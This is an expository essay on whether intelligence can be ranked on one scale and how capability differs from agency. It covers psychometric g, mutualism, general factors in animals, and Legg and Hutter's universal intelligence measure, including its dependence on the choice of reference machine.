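# Whether general intelligence lies on a single scale, and how capability relates to agency

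## What does it mean to say that one mind is more intelligent than another?

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of goals and environments, rather than at one kind of task. People use the idea to compare animals, people and, increasingly, computer systems, as when they say that a chimpanzee is cleverer than a mouse or that this year's AI model is smarter than last year's. The most familiar definition in AI research comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They distilled some seventy earlier definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", according to *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025).

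People who call one mind more intelligent than another usually assume two things. The first is that intelligence comes in amounts, so every mind could be placed on a single scale, above, below or level with any other. The second is that a more capable system will also be more of an agent, with aims that it pursues unprompted. These assumptions are independent. A machine could be at the top of the scale and do nothing until asked, and an animal that fits on no scale could pursue its goals persistently. Legg and Hutter's wording makes the two assumptions easy to confuse because it refers to an agent's ability to achieve goals without specifying whose goals they are.

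### Capability and agency

Capability means what a system can do when someone sets it a task, regardless of what it tends to do when left alone. A locksmith who can open every lock in town has that capability even on days when nobody calls. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines capability similarly, as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it can perform them.

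Agentic skill is the ability to carry out long, multi-step tasks, using tools and recovering from setbacks. A person organising a house move shows it by getting the furniture delivered by evening even though the van broke down that morning. Agentic disposition is the tendency to steer towards outcomes of one's own across situations, without instructions at each step. A cat that wants to go out will try the door, then the window, then wake its owner. The cat could never organise a house move, and the organiser may be doing it only because a client is paying. Agentic skill is part of capability, but agentic disposition is distinct from capability and may or may not grow with it.

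Most of the AI systems that people now compare are built around language models. A language model is a neural network, made of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the connections whenever the model makes mistakes, until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the next stage, called post-training. Developers refine the model on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. They compare the resulting models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

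An AI agent is roughly a model with tools and extra software that let it plan and act in the world with limited human oversight, though no definition is generally accepted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to take actions that directly affect their environment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveys definitions that tend to stress autonomy, goal-directedness and long, complex tasks, but does not choose among them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses a spectrum of "agenticness" made up of environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time.

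Lists like these mix skill with disposition. Finishing a long task is a skill, but "goal-directed" could mean either that the software works steadily towards a goal the user typed in or that it has goals the user never gave it. A company that sells an "AI agent" tells the buyer something about the software's agentic skill but very little about its disposition.

### Three systems and three tasks

Suppose three systems sit the same three tests, each marked out of 10.

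| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 5 |

System A dominates system B if A is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. If A dominates B, we can rank them without deciding which tasks matter, because A ranks higher however the tasks are weighted.

C is hard to rank against A and B because it has the best score on task 1 and the worst on task 2. It beats A on one of the three tasks and B on two. Adding up the scores gives 24 for A, 18 for C and 15 for B, but this weights every task equally, and someone who only needs task 1 done would choose C. Without some rule for weighting the tasks, the scores give only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. On a single scale, any two systems can be compared, and either one ranks above the other or they tie.

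Real systems often look like C. The chess computer Deep Blue outplayed the best humans and could do nothing else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that writers on AI nevertheless place such programs below humans because humans can do a far wider range of things. This ranking also uses a weighing rule, one that favours breadth, which is reasonable for many purposes. Newer systems are much broader than Deep Blue, but their abilities are still uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of leading models "jagged" because the same system can excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks.

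Even a complete ranking of minds doesn't show how far apart they are. Measuring those distances requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses thermometers to explain this. Going from 1 to 2 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 2 to 3, but that doesn't make 2 degrees twice as hot as 1, because zero Celsius is an arbitrary starting point. Saying that one temperature is twice another requires a scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin.

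Test scores seldom have even the equal intervals of the Celsius scale. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that she is 50% better. In the table, A leads B by 3 points on every task, but we can't infer that the three leads are equally large. Going from 6 to 9 on one test might take a week's practice, while going from 5 to 8 on another might take a different kind of mind. The essay draws a comparison with football, where Zinedine Zidane was better than the average professional, who is better than the average child in a playground, but there is no natural unit for measuring the two gaps.

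A person who calls one mind more intelligent than another may mean that it dominates the other, ranks higher, or leads by a certain amount. Each claim needs more support than the one before it. The texts that introduced the single-scale picture to AI switch between these claims rather freely.

### Where the single line comes from

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good proposed starting with a machine whose latent intelligence matched a small lizard's. A machine to match a baby would cost many times more, but a "further small percentage increase in cost" would then bring engineers to the baby Newton and beyond. Good thus treats lizard, infant and genius as having different amounts of one quantity, which engineers can increase by spending more.

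Good's better-known definition came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Read strictly, this requires a machine to beat every human at every intellectual activity, so nobody has to decide how much chess should count relative to poetry. The definition does not help us judge the intelligence of machines that fall short of it, including one that beats everybody at nearly everything but loses at a few things.

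In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes the passage and then defines a superintelligence as an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He acknowledges that this definition assumes intelligence is a real property and that one system's intelligence can be compared with another's.

The image of intelligence as a line owes much to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used to draw it in lectures. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes the line as everyday life suggests it, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. It then redraws the line with mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein all near the left, leaving room on the right for far greater minds. Yudkowsky argues that the two humans have nearly the same brain, with the same prefrontal cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, while a chimpanzee's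 brain differs much more in design from either. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

Both men could accept the same ordering of minds, but they disagreed about the spacing, and neither had a unit that could settle it. Yudkowsky was measuring differences in brain design, which may be a poor guide to differences in what brains can do, since a small change in design can matter a great deal, as a tiny difference in the cut of a key decides whether it opens the lock. Judged by contributions to physics, Einstein belongs far to the right of almost everyone. The diagram is a good warning that human genius need not be near the upper limit, but it is not a valid measurement of the distances between minds.

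Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) stood the line on end and plotted it against time. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, follows the curve upward. Machine intelligence passes the human level, then a "crossover" after which the system itself does most of the work of improving it, then the level of human civilisation as a whole, and at last "strong superintelligence". Bostrom also offers an equation:

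rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improvement, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A rate of change is a difference divided by a time, so the equation for the rate of change of intelligence has a definite meaning only if differences in intelligence do, which requires at least an interval scale. One member of the reading group raised this problem by asking whether a computer is twice as smart as another because it computes twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by some fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead.

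Bostrom's verbal definition is more modest than the graph. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", which is close to dominance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the assumption behind the graph the linear model of intelligence. They use "linear" to describe the ranking, not the speed of progress, since even someone who expects intelligence to grow exponentially needs an ordered quantity to put on the vertical axis. They reject the model, mainly because they think any weighting of tasks is arbitrary.

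### Realists and pluralists

Disagreement about whether intelligence lies on a single scale often goes back to disagreement about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two camps, whose members seldom state their position outright but reveal it in their choice of methods. Intelligence realists hold that a single computational process constitutes intelligence in every system that has it, that science can discover this process, and that systems can be ranked by how well they approximate it. Pluralists reject these claims and think intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, each of which makes sense only within the surroundings and history that shaped it, so comparing "intelligence" across systems is impossible or meaningless.

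Realists' preferred model is Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward across all environments. Many realists also treat the general factor that psychologists extract from human test scores as a real capacity and not just a statistical summary. But a universal ideal does not by itself rank systems, because two systems can fall short of it in different ways, as A and C both fall short of a perfect row of tens. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that believing in an optimum does not commit anyone to ranking all systems. A realist who also wants a ranking needs a further argument about how to measure the shortfall.

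Pluralists often use animals as evidence. Desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This method would be useless in a forest, among obstacles and landmarks. A realist can reply that ants and humans solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. The pluralist answers that "path planning" is a description imposed by human observers, and that ants and humans face different problems because they are different agents in different places.

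Someone who objects to weighting and adding up the scores in each row of the table still accepts that each column is the same test for every system in it. A thoroughgoing pluralist denies even that, and if the pluralist is right, A no longer dominates B. The denial is hard to believe of two language models answering the same thousand questions, but easier to believe of a human and an octopus, which does a good part of its neural processing in its arms.

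Few researchers have to choose strictly between one universal intelligence and many separate kinds. One may believe in a universal process but test each domain separately because no universal measure is workable yet. Another may believe in many kinds of intelligence and study each by breaking it down into algorithms. Large benchmarks often combine the two approaches, with separate results for law, mathematics and social reasoning as well as an overall ranking.

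Views about the scale also tend to go together with views about agency. Oldenburg and colleagues connect realism with the expectation that sufficiently advanced systems will develop coherent goals and pursue them across domains. None of the three realist claims entails this expectation. A system could have a universal capacity for achieving goals and still receive every goal from somebody else.

Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with pluralism. If intelligence is whatever cognitive strategy lets a creature get by in its own surroundings, then every surviving species is intelligent and the term explains nothing. They suggest that pluralists turn to other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is given its environment, and how innovative it is compared with others. These properties are all relative to a particular set of systems, so they are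 compatible with pluralism.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, the same three researchers propose dropping "intelligence" from AI evaluation and measuring generality instead. They initially define generality as a model's expected performance over a probability distribution of tasks. If each task in the table is equally likely, A scores 8, C scores 6 and B scores 5. The probabilities act as weights on the task scores, so equal probabilities must give the same order as the totals.

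Dhar and colleagues see that an average hides too much: one system may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest, with the same mean. So they add a second measure. Let ψ(h) be a model's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and let h̄ be the average difficulty weighted by that success rate. The spread S and the generality Γ are then

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,  Γ = 1/S

A small spread is meant to show that a model succeeds on the easier tasks and then declines cleanly as difficulty rises. But the formula as written gives a generality of about 3.5 to a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 4 gets only about 0.43, even though it solves every task the first model does and harder ones too. Γ may be informative about the pattern of a model's successes, but it has to be read alongside a measure of their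 level, so comparing models takes two numbers rather than a single scale.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer a less drastic way to keep the word "intelligence". They define it as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. On this view, intelligence comes in degrees along many dimensions. The charge of emptiness has little force here, because it was aimed at a pluralism that judges every creature only by its own niche. A milder pluralist can still say that A is better than B across the tasks they share, without ranking C.

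## What did a century of mental testing find?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Profiles like system C's, with the best score on one task and the worst on another, are therefore rarer among people than they would be if abilities were unrelated. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in perfect step, 0 when a high score on one test doesn't help predict whether the other score is high or low, and negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other.

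### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's performance at school with their ability to tell apart tones, shades and weights. His best-known table comes from a boys' preparatory school. He adjusted the class rankings for age because older boys would otherwise have ranked higher. He based the correlations with pitch on only 22 pupils, all of whom took music lessons.

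| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. They also follow a regular order, with classics correlating most highly with almost everything and music and pitch correlating least. A single common factor would produce this order. If each subject depends partly on the common factor and partly on something specific to that subject, the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings, where a subject's loading is how strongly it depends on the common factor. A subject with a high loading therefore correlates relatively highly with all the rest.

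Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw on one "fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He estimated the ratio of the common to the specific factor at 99 to 1 for classics, 49 to 51 for music and 19 to 81 for judging weights. Closely similar activities also shared something beyond the common factor. Latin grammar and Latin translation, for example, had something in common that French lacked.

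Spearman's boldest claim was that what different kinds of schoolwork have in common is identical to what the senses have in common. At a village school, ratings of intelligence correlated with sensory tests at an average of 0.38. The ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sensory tests with one another at 0.25. Spearman corrected for errors of measurement by dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25, which gives slightly more than 1. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the estimates in the formula must have been imprecise. Spearman wrote that his law needed far more evidence before anyone accepted it as a general principle. The positive correlations have held up much better than the identity he inferred from them.

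### From correlations to a general factor

Principal component analysis summarises a table of correlations. The analyst first rescales each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely scores spread. The total variance of n tests is then n. Next, the analyst finds the weighted sum of the tests that has the largest variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variance. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table. Dividing that eigenvalue by n gives the component's share of the total variance.

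Take four tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5. Nothing distinguishes one test from another, so the best weights are equal, and each must be ½ for the squares to add up to 1. The variance of the weighted sum has a part from each test and a part from each of the six pairs:

4 × (½)² + 2 × 6 × (½ × ½ × 0.5) = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5

The largest eigenvalue is 2.5 out of a total of 4, so the first component accounts for 62.5% of the variance. The other three each have an eigenvalue of 0.5 and account for 12.5%. The same calculation on Spearman's table gives a largest eigenvalue of about 4.1 out of 6, or 68%.

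These percentages are easy to misread because they depend on the number of tests. When n tests all correlate at r, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r, and the first component's share of the variance is that value divided by n. At a correlation of 0.5, the share is 75% with two tests, 62.5% with four and 55% with ten. With four uncorrelated tests, every component would still carry 25%.

Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, is meant to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. In the four-test example, it gives every test a loading of about 0.71 on the general factor, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The factor therefore accounts for about half of each test's variance. The principal component's share is higher because a sum of test scores always includes some of what is specific to each test.

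When all the correlations in a table are positive, the first principal component gives every test a positive weight. This is a mathematical theorem, so finding such a component adds no evidence for a general ability beyond the positive correlations themselves. The component's size and whether it stays the same when the tests change are informative.

Even with a large general factor, test scores alone don't rank many pairs of people. If scores on the four tests follow a bell curve, one of two randomly chosen people will beat the other on all four only 40% of the time. The figure would be 12.5% if the tests were unrelated, so the positive manifold makes this much more common. But in the other 60% of pairs, each person is better at something, and ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give each test. Principal component analysis supplies weights chosen to spread out the combined scores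 of the people tested.

### The pattern in human test scores

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human data. Psychologists call the general factor g. Some of the remaining variance is shared within groups of related tests, such as verbal or spatial ones. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone at first rejected g and proposed seven separate factors. But these factors correlated with one another, which implies a further factor above them, and Thurstone later accepted g at that higher level, as *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* recounts.

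The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data in a 1993 survey that did much to settle the matter. He arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones above them, and g at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on acquired knowledge, and crystallised knowledge, which is what a person has learned and can use. Carroll's scheme includes both a general factor and an ability profile, so two people with the same g can have quite different broad abilities.

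Krakauer cites research in which general factors from independently constructed test batteries correlated above 0.95, so different batteries would rank people similarly on g. This is strong evidence that g does not depend heavily on which tests a psychologist chooses. It is weaker evidence that g covers everything people might call intelligence, because the designers of the batteries shared ideas about what an intelligence test should include. For instance, batteries for humans seldom test social understanding.

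### Why a general factor does not prove a general faculty

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) uses thermometers and an economic index to distinguish two interpretations of g. On the causal interpretation, people differ in some underlying quantity, and this makes their test scores rise and fall together. Similarly, readings from several mediocre thermometers in many different places correlate because temperature, a real quantity, causes them all. On the other interpretation, g is only an index of a complicated system. An economic index, for example, summarises correlated figures about companies but doesn't cause the companies to prosper.

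The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how the correlations could arise without a general faculty. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small elements whose quality varies independently from person to person. Each test draws on each element with probability one half, and a person's score is the sum of their values for the elements used. A test then uses about 500 elements and shares about 250 of them with any other test. The correlation between two tests is the shared variance divided by the variance of one test, which is 250/500, or 0.5. Four such tests produce the table in the worked example, with a first component carrying 62.5% of the variance.

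In Thomson's model, g reflects the average quality of all a person's elements, even though nobody has a general faculty. Scores on the first component of those four tests would correlate with that average at about 0.89, so they would help to predict success at any new task that drew on many elements at random.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to this sampling theory, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) summarise in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. First, some very narrow tests load highly on g, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look like almost the same task but correlate only modestly, while some apparently unrelated tasks correlate highly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, although losing widely shared elements should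 impair abilities generally. In their 2017 paper, van der Maas and colleagues question how robust these findings are. They also point out that nobody seems able to make a test that measures strictly one thing, so some overlap between tests looks unavoidable.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. It drops Thomson's assumption that tests draw on every element equally often. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains, tests of all kinds draw frequently on general-purpose processes and less often on specialised ones, such as those for words or shapes. The general-purpose processes include executive functions, such as holding information in mind and suppressing a tempting wrong answer. A verbal test and a spatial test can then correlate without sharing any specialised process. A narrow test can also load highly on g if it demands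 a lot of attention, which would answer Jensen and Eysenck's first objection.

This brings Kovacs and Conway's theory fairly close to the view it opposes. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that working memory correlates with g at 0.72 on average, and that the two are statistically indistinguishable in some analyses. If working memory alone accounted for nearly all of g, a defender of a causal g could argue that working memory is that cause. The theory remains distinct only if several general-purpose processes contribute separately.

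### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) offer an explanation that requires neither a general faculty nor overlapping tests, and they illustrate it by comparing the mind to a lake. Researchers who measured water quality, plants and fish in many small lakes might find that lakes that do well on one measure tend to do well on the others, and could extract a general factor from the results. That factor could arise because clean water helps the plants, the plants help the fish, and so on, without the lakes containing any special energy.

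The corresponding theory of intelligence is called mutualism. Its equation for the growth of an ability xᵢ is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, with the sum running over all other abilities j.

The first part describes growth that starts quickly and levels off at a limit Kᵢ, which depends on the person's genes and environment. In the second part, Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child develop better problem-solving strategies, which in turn use memory more efficiently. The limits K differ from person to person and can be uncorrelated, in which case a person's limit for vocabulary doesn't help predict their limit for reasoning. The values of M are the same for everybody.

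Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it gets from the others:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

A person with an unusually high limit for one ability therefore ends up somewhat better at all of them. With four abilities whose limits are uncorrelated and equally variable, setting every Mᵢⱼ to about 0.16 gives correlations of 0.5 among the adult abilities. The first component again accounts for 62.5% of the variance. A common cause, a random overlap of elements and mutual help during growth can all produce the same table, so no analysis of the table could show which one produced it. Van der Maas and colleagues proved more generally that when all abilities help one another equally, mutualism predicts the same pattern as a single factor with equal loadings.

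Following people over time can separate the theories. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a study that tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those who began with better vocabulary made larger gains in reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model built on g or one built on investment theory, which holds that people use fluid reasoning to acquire knowledge but that knowledge does not improve reasoning. The study covers only two abilities and did not experimentally improve either one, so a third influence could have contributed to both gains.

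The psychologist Gilles Gignac has objected that g is stable from the age of three, whereas mutualism should make correlations grow during childhood. He also thought it unlikely that mutual influences would happen to resemble a single factor so closely. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. The equivalence with a single factor also shows that the resemblance need not be a coincidence. The interactions can be weak and sparse, and some can be negative, so mutualism is compatible with the finding that training in one skill usually transfers only to closely related ones.

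Defenders of a causal g have evidence beyond the correlations. Burkart and colleagues review evidence that g is heritable, that it correlates with brain size and the thickness of the cortex, and that it predicts school achievement, job performance and even survival. It predicts such outcomes better than specific abilities do on their own, so it is very hard to dismiss g as just a measure of skill at taking tests. But an index of many useful abilities would also predict success in life, and it could be heritable if the abilities were. After a century, nobody has established what a causal g is. Spearman suggested mental energy, and later candidates include processing speed, working memory and brain size, but none has won general acceptance. The explanations may each be partly right, as the 2017 paper allows.

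### General factors in animals

Researchers can also look for g in animals, which have no schools or written tests. The usual battery for mice includes learning to fear a signal, telling odours apart and finding a way through mazes. Burkart and colleagues report that the first factor generally explains 30% to 40% of the variance. In one experiment with 56 mice, it explained 38%. Differences in fear or physical fitness do not seem to explain the factor. Mice with higher g were also better at working out the meaning of a new item by elimination, a simple kind of reasoning.

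The results for other animals are more mixed. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, on 11 tasks. Burkart and colleagues count the results as evidence for g. A study of 99 chimpanzees also found g, but an earlier study of 106 chimpanzees, using similar tasks, did not. The earlier study didn't find g in two-year-old children either, so its chimpanzee result is hard to interpret. In 68 border collies, g explained only 17% of the variance. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) reported *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons*.

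The figures for mice look close to the human ones, but Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) judged the support for general intelligence in animals to be relatively weak. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, they combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287.

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we allow for the number of tests. If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.185, the largest eigenvalue is 1.74, so the first component accounts for 35% of the variance, well within the usual range for mice. With ten tests, the correlations must be about 0.33 for the first component to account for 40%. A mouse battery and a longer human battery can therefore produce similar percentages even though the human abilities are much more closely related. The average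 of 0.185 covers many species, so the correlations in mice alone may be higher or lower. Either way, we can't conclude from the percentages that mice have as strong a general factor as people do.

It is also unclear what the animal factor measures. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes that using different tasks can change the estimate of g. If every task in a battery requires an animal to associate a signal with a reward, individual differences in that one kind of learning will look like general intelligence.

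### Ranking individuals and ranking species

Burkart and colleagues distinguish g, a factor found among the members of one species, from G, a factor that ranks species against one another. To find G, researchers compare the typical performance of each species on many tasks. In an analysis of 62 primate species, based on reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, extracting hidden food and deception, G explained 65% of the variance. In another analysis, of 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of laboratory test, it explained 85%, though the statistical method makes this number hard to compare with other figures. G correlated with brain size in both analyses.

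These percentages are higher than the human figure for g, but Burkart and colleagues caution that a more varied sample produces a larger first factor. The higher percentages therefore don't show that species fit a single scale better than people do. In a comparison running from lemurs to great apes, large overall differences can obscure each species' particular strengths, which matter more among closely related species. A study of 99 animals from seven primate species found neither g nor G, although Burkart and colleagues think small samples and noisy individual scores may have hidden them.

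Neither factor guarantees the other. In each of two bird species, for example, the individuals that best remember where they hid their food might also be the best at opening puzzle boxes, so both species would have a g. But the first species might have a much better memory, while the second is much better at opening the boxes. Birds could be ranked within each species, but those rankings wouldn't determine which species is more intelligent.

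Burkart and colleagues' article drew objections on these grounds. In *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, Arden and Zietsch (2017) expressed concern about ranking species by cognitive ability. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, called general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Burkart and colleagues had themselves argued that researchers should check a factor against other evidence, such as brain size and reasoning ability, before equating it with general intelligence. The link between G and brain size gives some support for a real difference among primates, but it doesn't show how to compare a primate with an octopus.

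### What the factor leaves out

Because g is extracted from differences between people, it leaves out whatever they all have in common. Nearly every adult can recognise a friend's face and follow a simple conversation. A test of these abilities that everybody passed would have no variance, so it would correlate with nothing and contribute nothing to g. A mind without these abilities would be very unlike any human mind, but g would not measure the difference.

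The same limit applies to predicting one ability from another. In people, skill at arithmetic is a sign of a good vocabulary because the two go together in the population that psychologists have tested. That relationship doesn't extend to a pocket calculator, which does long division without mistakes but has no vocabulary. General factors also appear in the scores of AI models, but they describe how those models differ from one another.

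## Can all minds be ranked without an arbitrary choice of weights?

The weights behind a general factor depend on which people or animals took the tests, so a scale for all minds needs weights from somewhere else. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply them in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that definition into a formula that assigns a number to every possible agent.

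### A score over all computable environments

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the result of the toss is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but a clever agent notices if they are heavily biased and changes its guess.

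Legg and Hutter think almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern, provided that the agent is trying to get reward, which is an assumption about agency as well as ability. Their score for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E.

The set E contains every environment a computer could simulate in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

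The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit of program halves it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about a millionth. Some environments have to count for more than others, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 58 for k = 1 to 5.

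The score puts some simple agents in a sensible order. Deep Blue scores very low because it gets little reward outside chess. A program that just records which action has brought the most reward after each observation ranks above it. Remembering an extra round of history generally raises the score, and so does planning a step further ahead. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal, has the highest score possible. Legg and Hutter were unsure where to put humans. Because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, they wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms.

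Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical test to approximate them. Legg and Hutter had compared their definition of intelligence with the mathematical definition of randomness, which also uses Kolmogorov complexity and which statistical tests can only approximate. The comparison seems fair, because an incomputable score could still place all minds in a single order, even if nobody could work out that order.

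A harder problem is whether the formula produces a single ranking at all, since which agent ranks higher can depend on when their rewards are totalled. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round and sticks to it. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. The first agent has the larger total until round 640, and the second leads after that. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by capping each environment's total reward at 1, so the environment determines how much early success is worth. But this still requires a choice of how much weight to give each environment.

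### How the reference machine can change the order

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter define K relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program for one such machine will run on another with a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, which hardly matters for very long programs. But K is an exponent in the formula, so if a change of machine shortens one environment's program by ten bits relative to another's, the first environment's relative weight rises by a factor of 1,024.

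On the same three tasks, system A scored 9, 8 and 7, and system C scored 10, 3 and 5. Equal weights put A first, by 8 to 6, but weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 put C first, by 9.4 to 8.85. If the weights are based on program length and the program for task 1 is three bits shorter than the programs for tasks 2 and 3, task 1 counts eight times as much as either of them, and C wins by 8.8 to 8.7. With a two-bit difference, A would still be ahead.

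Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machines were simple, but they had no proof. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and described their results as "entirely negative".

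One of Leike and Hutter's constructions uses an environment in which the first action determines all rewards. An agent whose first action is to do nothing gets the maximum reward forever, while an agent that does anything else never gets any reward. A reference machine can have such a short program for this environment that it carries 99.9% of the weight. The weights of all other environments are divided by 1,000, as if each of their programs had grown by about ten bits. On this scale, an agent that never does anything scores above 0.999, while an AIXI built around the original machine scores below 0.001 if it starts with any other action. Leike and Hutter prove that every computable agent comes as close as we like to the top score on some reference machine, and that an AIXI designed for one machine can come close to the bottom on another.

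Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, much as we would call an exam bad if it gave 99.9% of its marks for leaving the first page blank. Nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural, so we can't simply exclude the rest. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive such an account from how easily machines simulate one another, but found that the calculation has no solution. Another proposal is to admit only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone still has to choose the standard.

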